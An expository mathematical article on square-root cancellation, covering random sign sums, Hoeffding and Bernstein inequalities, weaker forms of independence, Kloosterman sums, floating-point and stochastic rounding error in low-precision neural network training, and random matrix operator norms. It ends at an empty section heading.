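# Square-root cancellation: why sums of many small errors are usually far smaller than their worst-case bounds

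## Why independent errors add up like the square root of their number

Square-root cancellation is the tendency of n terms of size one, with unrelated signs, to have a sum of size about the square root of n, even though the sum could be as large as n. It appears wherever many small contributions of either sign are added, such as rounding errors in a long calculation, the entries of a random matrix, the signals passed between layers of a neural network, and the terms of certain sums over the whole numbers that carry information about the primes.

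A worst-case bound on such a sum holds for every instance the assumptions allow, while a typical-case bound holds for all but a small fraction of random instances. If the assumptions concern only the sizes of the terms, the best possible worst-case bound is n. For a million terms, this bound is usually around a thousand times the true sum. The ratio of a proved bound to the true value is called the bound's looseness.

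In *Better than squareroot cancellation in number theory*, Harper (2025) calls the square-root rule a familiar heuristic across much of mathematics and adds that the key words in its usual statement, including "typically", need some attention. The meaning of "typically" is plain for coin tosses.

### The sum of n random signs

Suppose we toss a fair coin n times, and let $\varepsilon_i = +1$ if toss i is heads and $\varepsilon_i = -1$ if it is tails. Let S be the sum of all n signs. Then $|S|$ is at most n, and it equals n only when every toss agrees, which happens in two of the $2^n$ possible patterns.

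To find the usual size of S, square it:

$$S^2 = \sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j = n + \sum_{i \neq j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j .$$

The squares contribute exactly n, whatever the signs. Each of the n(n−1) cross terms is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages to zero, and the average of $S^2$ is n. Since S averages to zero, its variance is also n and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$.

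With n = 10,000, the worst case is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 100. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of $S/\sqrt{n}$ approaches a normal distribution as n grows. So about two thirds of all patterns give a sum between −100 and 100, and about 95% give one between −200 and 200.

A variance of n does not by itself prove that the sum is often as large as $\sqrt{n}$, because a quantity that is almost always tiny and very rarely gigantic can have the same variance. Harper rules this out using the average of $S^4$, which is at most $3n^2$ for independent signs. If S were large only rarely, that average would have to be much bigger. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that |S| is at least $\sqrt{n/2}$, or about 71 in the running example, with probability at least 1/12. The true probability is a little under one half. So the sum of n random signs usually has size about $\sqrt{n}$,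 not much smaller.

If the terms have unequal sizes $a_i$, the worst case becomes the sum of the $|a_i|$ and the variance becomes the sum of the $a_i^2$. The ratio of the worst case to the standard deviation is largest when all the sizes are equal, where it is $\sqrt{n}$, and it shrinks as a few terms come to dominate. For example, one term of size 1,000 among thousands of size 1 largely determines the size of the sum, because no other term is large enough to cancel it.

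### How rare a large sum is

The bell curve suggests that 10,000 random signs have about 3 chances in ten million of summing to 500 or more, which is five times the standard deviation. But the central limit theorem cannot prove a figure that small, as Vershynin (2025) explains in *High-Dimensional Probability*. Its best general error estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which at n = 10,000 is one percent, far larger than the probability being estimated.

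A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits the probability that a random sum strays far from its mean. In the simplest one, Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a deviation of t or more in either direction is at most the variance divided by $t^2$. Here the bound is 10,000/250,000, or 4%, which is far above the actual probability.

Hoeffding's inequality does far better. For n independent random signs,

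$$P(S \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2n}\right).$$

The proof replaces the square in Chebyshev's argument with an exponential.

1. For any positive number λ, the event S ≥ t is the same as the event $e^{\lambda S} \ge e^{\lambda t}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level) bounds the probability by $e^{-\lambda t}$ times the average of $e^{\lambda S}$.
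2. The exponential turns the sum into a product, $e^{\lambda \varepsilon_1} \cdots e^{\lambda \varepsilon_n}$. Because the signs are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each factor averages to $\tfrac12(e^{\lambda} + e^{-\lambda}) = \cosh \lambda$.
3. Comparing power series term by term shows that $\cosh \lambda \le e^{\lambda^2/2}$. The bound is now $\exp(-\lambda t + n\lambda^2/2)$.
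4. This holds for every positive λ, so one may pick the best, λ = t/n, which gives the stated result.

For t = 500, the exponent is −12.5 and the bound is about 3.7 in a million. Including sums of −500 or below doubles it to 7.5 in a million. This is about twelve times the true probability, but the exponent is right, and that is what matters for most uses. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied certain missing factors in two of them.

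*Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994, a reprint of the 1963 paper) bounds sums of any independent terms with bounded range, not only signs. If term i always lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the probability that the sum exceeds its mean by at least t is at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum (b_i - a_i)^2)$.

This version uses nothing about a term except its range, which makes it wasteful when the terms are mostly zero. Suppose each of 10,000 independent terms is 0 with probability 0.99, and +1 or −1 with probability 0.005 each. The variance of the sum is only 100, so its typical size is 10. The range of each term still runs from −1 to 1, however, and Hoeffding's bound on the chance of a sum of 100 or more is a useless 61%. Bernstein's inequality brings in the variance. For independent terms with mean zero and size at most K, whose variances add up to $\sigma^2$,

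$$P(|S| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2/2}{\sigma^2 + Kt/3}\right).$$

In the example this is about 1 in $10^{16}$. While t is small beside $\sigma^2/K$, the bound falls off like a bell curve. Far beyond that point it falls off only exponentially in t, because a modest number of rare terms, all of one sign, can make a large sum. For ordinary signs Bernstein's inequality has no advantage: it gives 9.1 in a million at t = 500, slightly worse than Hoeffding's. (It also has a version for sums of random matrices.)

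Very small probabilities matter because we usually care about many sums at once. We can handle them together with the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. This is true because the number of events that happen is at least one whenever any of them happens, so its average is at least the probability that any of them happens. That average is the sum of the events' probabilities.

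For a million sums of 10,000 signs each, the union bound at a threshold of 500 is a million times 7.5 in a million, or 7.5, which is useless as a bound on a probability. At 700, Hoeffding's bound for a single sum is about 4.6 in $10^{11}$, so the chance that any of the million sums reaches 700 is below 1 in 20,000. Raising the threshold by 40% is therefore enough to make the union bound useful for a million sums. Chebyshev's inequality can't achieve this at any threshold up to the worst case of 10,000, where it still gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each sum and therefore a union bound of 100.

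Vershynin applies the same combination to random networks of friends, in which each pair among n people becomes friends independently with a fixed probability. One person's number of friends is a sum of independent terms with some average d, and the chance that it differs from d by 10% or more is at most $2e^{-cd}$ for some constant c. Once d is a large enough multiple of log n, these chances add up to at most 1% over all n people, so with at least 99% probability everyone's number of friends is within 10% of d. This condition on d is close to necessary, because when d is a fixed percentage below the natural logarithm of n, a large network almost certainly contains someone with no friends.

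### What weaker kinds of independence give

The variance calculation only needed each cross term $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ to average to zero, which for signs of mean zero means that they are uncorrelated. The sum of n such signs therefore has variance n, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to it. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality needed a much stronger assumption, because step 2 replaces the average of a product of all n factors with the product of their averages.

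Pairwise independence lies between the two. It means that any two of the terms are independent, though three or more together may not be. Luby and Wigderson (2005), in *Pairwise Independence and Derandomization*, give the smallest example, three bits with four equally likely outcomes, 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of the bits behave like two fair coin tosses. But the lecture notes *Basic Derandomization Techniques* (2015) point out that any two also determine the third, which is their parity: 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the sum is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise.

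The example extends to any number k of independent fair bits. Each non-empty subset of the bits gets a sign, which is +1 if the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are n = $2^k - 1$ signs.

The signs are pairwise independent. For any two different subsets, some bit lies in one but not the other. When all the other bits are fixed, the sign for the subset without that bit is fixed too, while the other sign is still +1 or −1 with equal probability.

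If all k bits are zero, which has probability $1/2^k = 1/(n+1)$, every sign is +1 and the sum is n. Otherwise, some bit is one. Each subset without that bit can be paired with the same subset plus that bit, and the two have opposite signs, so the total over all subsets is zero. That total includes +1 for the empty subset, which is not among the n signs, so the n signs sum to −1.

With 13 bits there are 8,191 signs. Because the signs are pairwise independent, the variance of their sum is 8,191, whose square root is about 90. But the sum is −1 in all but one case in 8,192, and in that case it is 8,191, the worst possible value. Fully independent signs would all come up +1 with probability $2^{-8191}$. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 1/8,191 on the probability of a sum that large, which is almost exactly the true probability here, so no theorem that uses only pairwise independence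 could improve on it by much.

Pairwise independence is still enough for any average that involves two terms at a time. Luby and Wigderson use it to divide the points of a network into two groups with many links between them. A random division separates the two ends of each link with probability one half, so on average half of the links cross between the groups. This calculation involves only two points at a time, so pairwise independent choices give the same average as fully independent ones. They also need far fewer random outcomes, about the square of the number of points, so a computer can try them all and keep a division in which at least half of the links cross.

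Independence among every four terms is enough to bound the expected fourth power of the sum, and independence among larger groups gives tighter bounds on the probability of a large sum. The proved bounds for 10,000 fair signs are as follows.

| Assumption about the signs | Bound on the chance that the sum reaches 500 in size |
|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, or independent in pairs | 4% |
| Any four independent | 0.48% |
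| All independent (Hoeffding) | 0.00075% |
| All independent (actual probability) | about 0.00006% |

Number theory has a similar but milder example than parity. A Dirichlet character modulo a prime r is a function χ on the whole numbers that repeats with period r, takes complex values of size one (or zero at multiples of r), and satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). There are r − 1 of them. For any positive whole number x below r, the squared size of the sum of a character's first x values averages exactly x over all the characters, just as for coin tosses. But Harper proved in 2023 that for most characters the sum is smaller than $\sqrt{x}$, by a factor that grows without limit when x and r/x both grow. The factor grows like the fourth root of an iterated logarithm, which is only about 1.3 when the smaller of x and r/x is a million. The values of a character are dependent because of the multiplication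 rule. The values at 2 and 3 fix the value at 6, for example, much as a few bits fix all the parity signs. The average square is still x because a minority of characters have larger sums.

### How little correlation it takes

Suppose now that any two of the n signs have the same small correlation r. Each of the n(n−1) cross terms then averages r, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = n + n(n-1)\,r .$$

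The first part grows like n and the second like $n^2$. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the first part is 10,000 and the second is 999,900, so the typical size of the sum is about 1,005, ten times what independence would give. As n grows, the ratio of the typical size to the worst case falls toward $\sqrt{r}$, here one tenth, but never below it.

A correlation of 0.01 between two signs is easy to overlook, because it means they agree 50.5% of the time. One way to produce it among 10,000 terms is to toss a shared coin at the start and have each term copy that coin with probability 0.1, and otherwise toss its own. If the shared coin shows heads, each term is +1 with probability 55%, and the sum lands near 1,000. If it shows tails, the sum lands near −1,000. The shared coin accounts for nearly the entire sum, but someone who watched only two of the terms would need on the order of 10,000 repetitions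 to detect the correlation.

Negative correlation reduces the variance of the sum. If r equals −1/(n−1), the lowest correlation that every pair among n signs can share, the variance is zero and the signs cancel completely.

The square-root rule also fails when the terms have heavy tails, meaning here that very large values are not rare enough for the variance to be finite, so the calculation with squares does not apply. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which arises as the ratio of two independent normal variables. The average of n independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, so the sum grows like n. The largest term is typically of order n, and the others are too small to cancel it. With less extreme tails, the growth can be slower than n but still faster than the square root. If the chance of a term larger than x falls off like $x^{-1.5}$, with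 both signs equally likely, the sum grows like $n^{2/3}$, which for 10,000 terms is several hundred instead of one hundred.

### Most sums, and one given sum

All the probabilities so far describe a process that produces signs. A fixed list of 10,000 signs has a sum but no variance, and no theorem about coins can determine whether that sum is 64 or 3,112. The identity $S^2 = n + \sum \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ still holds for the list, but its cross terms are now definite numbers. If S is 1,000, for example, it follows without any assumption about chance that 50.5% of all pairs in the list agree.

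Number theorists often work in between, with a definite family of sums, such as the one given by the characters above. As Harper points out, "typically" then means "for most members of the family", and such a theorem does not identify the exceptions. For a single given sum, the options are to compute it, prove a bound from the structure of its terms, or assume that the terms behave as if they were unrelated.

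Computing the sum of a short list is trivial, but computing the largest of a huge number of sums is not. Suppose 10,000 random signs fill a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, and a player can reverse all the signs in any rows and columns to make the total as large as possible. The player has $2^{200}$ choices. For each fixed choice, the total is still a sum of 10,000 independent random signs, so by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches 1,700 with probability at most $e^{-144.5}$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one choice reaches 1,700 is at most $2^{200}$, about $e^{138.6}$, times this, which is below 0.003. So for more than 99.7% of all tables, the player cannot reach 1,700.

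This doesn't show whether a particular table is among the 99.7%, and there are too many choices to try them all. A certificate would help, that is, data that can be checked quickly to prove a bound for one particular instance. We can get one here by treating the table as a matrix and computing its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The player can never achieve more than a hundred times that norm. For a typical table this limit is close to 2,000, which is somewhat worse than 1,700 but is proven for that specific table.

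Proofs that use a sum's structure can give even stronger results. Let p be a prime and let a and b be whole numbers that p does not divide. For each x from 1 to p − 1, write $\bar{x}$ for the number whose product with x leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The Kloosterman sum adds up the p − 1 terms $\exp(2\pi i (ax + b\bar{x})/p)$, each a complex number of size one. The Weil bound is a worst-case bound: the sum has size at most $2\sqrt{p}$ for all such a and b. For p = 10,007 that is about 200, against a trivial bound of 10,006. The Weil bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because with a = 1 the sum is of order $\sqrt{p}$ for 99% of the values of b. Harper contrasts this success with the many problems in number theory where anything close to square-root cancellation is extremely hard to prove, especially for individual sums.

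The third possibility is a heuristic estimate, which treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, and stays open to revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the principle behind it, which is to take the average of XY to be the average of X times the average of Y when there is no information about how X and Y are related. For a list of balanced signs, this sets every cross term to zero and gives an estimate of $\sqrt{n}$. One of the paper's examples is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, produces an output of 256 zeros. If the inputs to each internal operation are treated as independent, each 256-bit input has a $2^{-256}$ chance of doing so. There are $2^{256}$ such inputs, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

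Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. One is chance, as when a fair coin gives an unusual run. The other, which they call defeasibility, is that somebody may notice a relation that changes the answer completely. For example, if we presume independence, we predict with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, until we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probabilities in the estimate don't include the risk of such a discovery. The 8,191 parity signs carry the same risk. Every pair is independent, so the natural estimate for the size of their sum is 90. Once we take the 13 bits into account, the estimate of the sum becomes −1, with a remote chance of 8,191.

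The presumption of square-root cancellation can hold for one sum and fail for a closely related one. *Square-root cancellation for sums of coefficients of GL(m)-automorphic forms* (2026) reviews sums of number-theoretic functions over the values of a random polynomial. It reports exact square-root cancellation for the Möbius function, which is 0 if a number has a repeated prime factor and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The cancellation is better than square-root for the square of that function, which only records whether a prime factor repeats, and worse for the von Mangoldt function, which picks out primes and their powers.

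An estimate accounts only for the correlations someone has noticed, but a proof, as Christiano and colleagues observe, has to rule out all the others. Even very weak correlations can matter. By the formula for correlated signs, when n = 10,000, an average correlation of 0.0001 across the roughly fifty million pairs doubles the variance.

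## Rounding errors in long computer sums

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, as a whole number with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. Half precision (fp16), a format common in machine learning, keeps 11 binary digits. Its numbers are 1/1,024 apart between 1 and 2 and 1/512 apart between 2 and 4. The gap doubles at each power of two, so above 2,048 the format cannot represent odd whole numbers. When the exact result of an operation lies between two neighbouring numbers, the default rule, round-to-nearest, picks the closer one. In a tie, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

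The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that round-to-nearest can make in one rounding. For a format with p digits it is $2^{-p}$, which in half precision is $2^{-11}$, or about 0.05%. Unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format, every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division satisfies

$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

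where fl denotes the computed result.

### The worst-case bound

Suppose we add $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from left to right. Each new running total is $\hat s_k = (\hat s_{k-1} + x_k)(1 + \delta_k)$. Unrolling this, as *TAO* (2025) does to set tolerances for checking the outputs of neural networks, gives

$$\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \prod_{j=i}^{n} (1 + \delta_j), \qquad \delta_1 = 0 .$$

Each term picks up one factor for every addition it passes through. A product of at most $n$ such factors differs from 1 by at most $(1+u)^n - 1$, which is about $nu$ when $nu$ is small. The error of the sum is therefore at most about $nu \sum |x_i|$. The same holds for an inner product $\sum a_i b_i$, where each term has one extra factor from its multiplication.

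In half precision, the error bound nu reaches 100% at n = 2,048. At n = 10,000 it is 488%, so it can't guarantee a single correct digit. The exact expression $(1+u)^n - 1$ reaches 100% at about n = 1,420. The most common textbook constant, nu/(1 − nu), reaches 100% at n = 1,024 and is undefined at n = 2,048. *A framework for trackable and modular rounding error analysis* (2026) compares these constants, which agree closely when nu is small.

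These percentages are relative to $\sum |x_i|$. If the terms largely cancel, the true sum is much smaller, and the error relative to it is larger by a factor of $\sum |x_i| / |\sum x_i|$, called the condition number. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) saves computing time by giving more digits to inner products with large condition numbers than to the others.

The factor n comes from adding left to right, where the first term passes through all the additions. If we instead add the terms in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, each of 10,000 terms passes through at most 14 additions, so the worst-case bound falls to about 0.7%.

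### The square-root rule and its proof

In 1961 James Wilkinson, a pioneer of rounding-error analysis, suggested that, because of statistical effects, the function of n in such a bound could usually be "replaced by something which is no bigger than its square root". Mary and Higham (2019) quote him in their talk slides. The table compares the two estimates.

| Format | u | n at which nu = 100% | nu at n = 10,000 | √n·u at n = 10,000 |
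|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 256 | 3,906% | 39% |
| Half precision | $2^{-11}$ | 2,048 | 488% | 4.9% |
| Single precision | $2^{-24}$ | 16.8 million | 0.06% | 0.0006% |

The paper behind the talk, *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019), turned the rule into a theorem. Assume that $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ are independent random variables with mean zero and size at most u. Then for any λ > 0, the product of the n factors $1 + \delta_i$ differs from 1 by at most

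$$\exp\!\left(\lambda \sqrt{n}\, u + \frac{n u^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; \lambda \sqrt{n}\, u ,$$

except with probability at most $2\exp(-\lambda^2 (1-u)^2/2)$.

The proof uses the logarithm of the product, which is a sum of n independent terms $\log(1+\delta_i)$, each of size at most u/(1 − u). Because the logarithm is curved, the mean of each term differs slightly from zero, by at most $u^2/(1-u)$, and these n means account for the second term in the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum strays from its mean, and taking the exponential gives the result. This result holds for every n, whereas earlier treatments relied on the central limit theorem and so applied only when n was "sufficiently large".

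The bound on the failure probability is 27% at λ = 2, 2.2% at λ = 3 and 0.07% at λ = 4. An inner product contains n of these products, one for each term. Higham and Mary use the union bound to limit the chance that any of them fails, which multiplies the bound on the failure probability by n. For 10,000 terms in half precision, 99% certainty requires λ of about 5.4, and the error bound is then 30%, six times Wilkinson's estimate. The required λ grows slowly with the length of the computation. Solving n linear equations by elimination involves about n³/3 products, but λ = 13 is enough for n up to ten billion.

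Higham and Mary used λ = 1 in their experiments, although the theorem gives no guarantee at that value because its bound on the failure probability exceeds 1. They computed 5,000 single-precision inner products of random vectors with entries between 0 and 1. The bound failed once, and λ = 1.02 would have covered that case. The errors also grew like $\sqrt{n}$, as predicted. In half precision, with vectors of about a thousand entries, the errors were around 1%. They also factorised 1,139 matrices from practical applications in double precision. The bound failed for two of these with λ = 1 and for none with λ = 2.26, though it was often still several orders of magnitude above the actual error.

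For vectors with entries between −1 and 1, the errors hardly grew with n. The rounding at step k changes the running total $s_k$ by $\delta_k s_k$, so the final error is about $\sum \delta_k s_k$. If the terms are positive, $s_k$ grows like k and the error is typically of order $n^{1.5}u$. Dividing by $\sum |x_i|$, which is of order n, leaves $\sqrt{n}\,u$. If the terms have random signs, square-root cancellation keeps $s_k$ to about $\sqrt{k}$. The error is then of order nu, and dividing by n leaves a multiple of u that doesn't depend on n. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, later proved smaller bounds of this kind for data with zero or small mean.

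### When the errors have the same sign

Round-to-nearest is deterministic, so every rounding error δ is fixed for a given input and order of operations. The theorem's probabilities come from a model of these errors, and how well the model fits depends on the data.

The square-root estimate can fail badly, as it does when adding ones in half precision. The totals are exact up to 2,048. The next total should be 2,049, but this lies halfway between the representable numbers 2,048 and 2,050, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2,048. The same thing happens at every later step, so after 10,000 ones the computed sum is still 2,048. This is called stagnation, when each new term is too small to change the total. The last 7,952 additions each lose exactly 1, so the final error is about 80%, compared with the square-root estimate of 5%.

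Stagnation can also occur when the terms are unequal. Higham and Mary computed an inner product of two vectors with 100 million random entries between 0 and 1, in single precision. For about the first million steps, the error followed the square-root estimate. After that, the total was so large that more and more of the new terms were too small to change it. The average δ became clearly negative, and the error grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$. In half precision, this begins at around 10,000 terms.

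Errors can also have the same sign well before a sum stagnates. If every term is the same, then while the running total stays between two consecutive powers of two, the spacing of the floating-point numbers is constant and each addition makes the same absolute error. The sign may change when the total crosses a power of two, but there are few crossings, and in Higham and Mary's tests with constant vectors the error grew roughly in proportion to n. Rounding errors that reinforced each other had already appeared in calculations on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

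The same rounding error can also enter a sum many times. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives the example of a number slightly above 1 whose bfloat16 rounding error is 1/512. If a program multiplies each of 4,096 ones by the rounded number and adds the results, the error is exactly 4,096/512 = 8. A bound that treats the 4,096 errors as independent allows an error of only 1.42.

### Stochastic rounding

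Stochastic rounding makes the errors average zero by design. It rounds a number up or down at random, and the probability of each neighbour is higher the closer it is. A number 30% of the way from the lower neighbour to the upper one goes up with probability 30%, so the average result is the number itself. (Rounding up or down with equal probability doesn't have this property.)

When we add 1s in half precision this way, 2,049 becomes 2,048 or 2,050 with probability 1/2 each. Just above 4,096, where representable numbers are 4 apart, each added 1 raises the total by 4 with probability 1/4. After 10,000 additions, the expected total is exactly 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 164, or 1.6%.

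The errors still aren't independent, because each rounding changes the running total, which affects the possible errors of later roundings. But each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that this weaker property, called mean independence, is enough. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version that requires mean independence instead of full independence. The bound is the same as before with u replaced by 2u, because stochastic rounding may choose the farther neighbour.

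The bound holds for every input, including constant vectors and long positive sums, and the only probability in it comes from the random numbers the computer draws. Connolly and colleagues also proved that the expected computed value equals the exact value for sums, inner products, matrix products and triangular systems of equations. The proof doesn't extend to general elimination, which divides by computed quantities, because the average of 1/X is not 1 divided by the average of X.

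The general bound is loose for the sum of 10,000 ones. At 99% certainty it allows an error of about 71%, partly because it doubles u and partly because it uses a union bound over the 10,000 terms. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which calculates the variance of the error and applies Chebyshev's inequality. Using this example's variance, that approach gives a bound of 16%.

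Even with perfect random numbers, stochastic rounding has a larger mean squared error than round-to-nearest. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap, the mean squared error is one sixth of the squared gap with stochastic rounding and one twelfth with round-to-nearest. In the experiments of Connolly and colleagues, round-to-nearest was slightly more accurate for vectors with entries between −1 and 1, where its errors already cancelled. Some programs also depend on properties that stochastic rounding lacks. For example, the computed value of $x/\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ can exceed 1, and a program that then takes its inverse cosine will fail.

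### Training and running neural networks with few digits

Training a neural network adds up a huge number of small corrections, often in formats with few digits, so a small rounding bias can matter a great deal. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one well-known failure to such a bias. The training error of GPT-2, a small language model, sometimes exploded after several thousand steps when people trained it in bfloat16 with a fast method called flash attention.

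Attention computes weighted sums of numbers from different positions in a text. In this method the largest weight, before normalisation, is exactly 1, and sometimes several weights tie for largest. In the part of the network where the failure began, the numbers with weight 1 were mostly negative. Adding two of them often produced a result with one more binary digit than the format could hold, and small contributions from the other terms made the halfway cases round to the more negative neighbour, so the rounding errors were mostly negative. The weight-update calculation multiplied these errors by other quantities that were also mostly negative, which gave mostly positive errors. Those errors then multiplied matrices that were similar across words and training steps, so they kept pushing the network's weights in the same direction.

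Qiu and Yao tested this explanation by changing the calculation so that tied weights fall below 1, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Training then ran for 600,000 steps without an explosion. Computing only the weighted sum in single precision also prevented the failure. They studied one failure in GPT-2, and other instabilities may have other causes.

Four-bit training tolerates even less bias, since the usual format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale that a block of numbers shares. According to *Quartet II* (2026), all four-bit training methods known to its authors use stochastic rounding to keep the gradients, which determine the weight updates, free of bias. But using it everywhere does harm. In tests that *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and a trillion tokens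 (pieces of text), training converged when stochastic rounding was applied to the gradients, but diverged when it was applied to the weights or the activations (the signals passed between layers). The paper suggests that this may be because each stochastic rounding has a larger error.

If each of n errors has a bias b and a random part of size σ, the biases add up to nb and the random parts to about $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The total bias is the larger of the two once n exceeds $(\sigma/b)^2$. For shorter sums, it is better to reduce σ than b. In *Four Over Six* (2025), a slightly biased way of rounding gradients worked better than two unbiased alternatives, possibly because its individual errors were smaller.

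A similar calculation gives the number of random bits a chip needs for stochastic rounding. With r bits, the probability of rounding up can be wrong by about $2^{-r}$, which biases each rounding by up to about $2^{-r}$ gaps. Over n additions the bias can reach $n2^{-r}$ gaps, while the random errors add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ gaps. The two are equal when r is half the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 7 bits for 10,000 terms. In a detailed analysis of sums and inner products, El Arar and colleagues report that this value best balances accuracy against the number of random bits. Current chips often use more. AMD's MI300, for example, uses 20 or 21 bits when converting to 8-bit formats.

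*LAMP* (2026) points out that worst-case rounding bounds for running a trained network grow exponentially with the number of layers, and instead controls the error made at each step. Shi applies both kinds of bound to a narrower task, testing the small GPU programs that carry out individual operations. Shi's tool calculates an allowed error for each output number from the actual input, and tracks roundings that several numbers share. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct programs on each of two GPUs. It also caught 116 of 124 deliberately inserted faults, while four tests with fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83.

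The tool normally assumes that most rounding errors have mean zero. Shi found that the matrix units of both GPUs round their running totals toward zero, so the tool uses a worst-case bound for those errors. It can also use worst-case bounds throughout, which avoids the assumption but makes the test less sensitive. On one set of 20 half-precision inputs, the test exposed a real past bug every time with the probabilistic bounds and never with the worst-case bounds.

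## The norm of a random matrix and of a trained weight matrix

Unlike a single sum, a matrix produces a different set of sums for each vector it multiplies. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so a bound on that norm has to hold for every vector. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is much easier to calculate, but it doesn't depend on the signs of the entries.

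Every n-by-n matrix with entries +1 and −1 has Frobenius norm n. If all the entries are +1, the operator norm is also n, because when the matrix multiplies a vector with equal coordinates, the terms in each row add without cancellation. If the entries are independent random signs, the operator norm is usually about $2\sqrt{n}$. For n = 1,000, the all-ones matrix has operator norm 1,000 and the random one about 63. No matrix of signs can have an operator norm below $\sqrt{n}$, here 31.6, because each column has that length and is the image of a unit vector.

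Testing a few random vectors would hardly reveal the difference. The average of the squared stretching factor over all directions is the squared Frobenius norm divided by n, so the root-mean-square stretching factor is 31.6 for both matrices. But the all-ones matrix stretches vectors only along one direction and sends every vector perpendicular to it to zero.

In general, an n-by-n matrix stretches n perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values. The largest is the operator norm, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. The all-ones matrix has one singular value of 1,000 and 999 zeros, while the random matrix spreads the same total over about a thousand directions. The stable rank measures this spread. It is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm, so, as *MSign* (2026) writes it,

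$$\|W\| = \frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}} .$$

The stable rank is 1 for the all-ones matrix and about 250 for the random one. It reaches its maximum of 1,000 when all the singular values are equal.

### Proving the random bound with a net

For unit vectors x and y, the number $y^{\top} M x$ is a sum of $n^2$ random signs with weights $y_i x_j$, whose squares add up to 1. The operator norm is the maximum of this number over all x and y. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the number is large for any one pair of vectors, but there are infinitely many pairs, so the union bound does not apply directly. The proof therefore uses a net, a finite set of test vectors chosen so that every unit vector is close to one of them. *Random Matrices II* (Chen and Jiang, 2020) divides the argument into three steps, given here for a matrix of random signs.

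1. Choose unit vectors one after another, each more than 1/4 away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every unit vector is now within 1/4 of a chosen one. Balls of radius 1/8 around the chosen vectors don't overlap, and they all fit in a ball of radius 9/8, whose volume is $9^n$ times that of a small ball. So the net has at most $9^n$ vectors. Now let x and y be the pair that attains the norm, and replace each by its nearest net vector. Each replacement changes $y^{\top} M x$ by at most a quarter of the norm, so some pair from the net reaches at least half the norm.
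2. For a fixed pair, Hoeffding's inequality says that $y^{\top} M x$ reaches t with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. At $t = 3\sqrt{n}$ this is $e^{-4.5n}$.
3. There are at most $81^n$ pairs, which is about $e^{4.39n}$. By the union bound, the chance that any of them reaches $3\sqrt{n}$ is below $e^{-0.1n}$. Otherwise the norm is at most $6\sqrt{n}$.

For n = 1,000 the norm is therefore below 190, except with probability less than $10^{-45}$. The tail bound must shrink exponentially in n because the number of test vectors grows exponentially. Chebyshev's inequality would bound the tail probability for each pair only by 1/(9n). In the game where a player reverses rows and columns of a table, the player had finitely many choices, so the union bound worked without a net.

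A finer net lowers the constant from 6 to about 4.3, but refining it further adds so many vectors that the gain is lost, so this argument never reaches the true constant of 2. The argument also works for a wide range of matrices. According to *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices* (2006), an m-by-n matrix whose independent entries have tails no heavier than a bell curve's has norm at most $C(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$, except with probability $e^{-c(m+n)}$. The same lecture describes the net method as the simplest of several tools for bounding such maxima.

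### The exact constant and the other singular values

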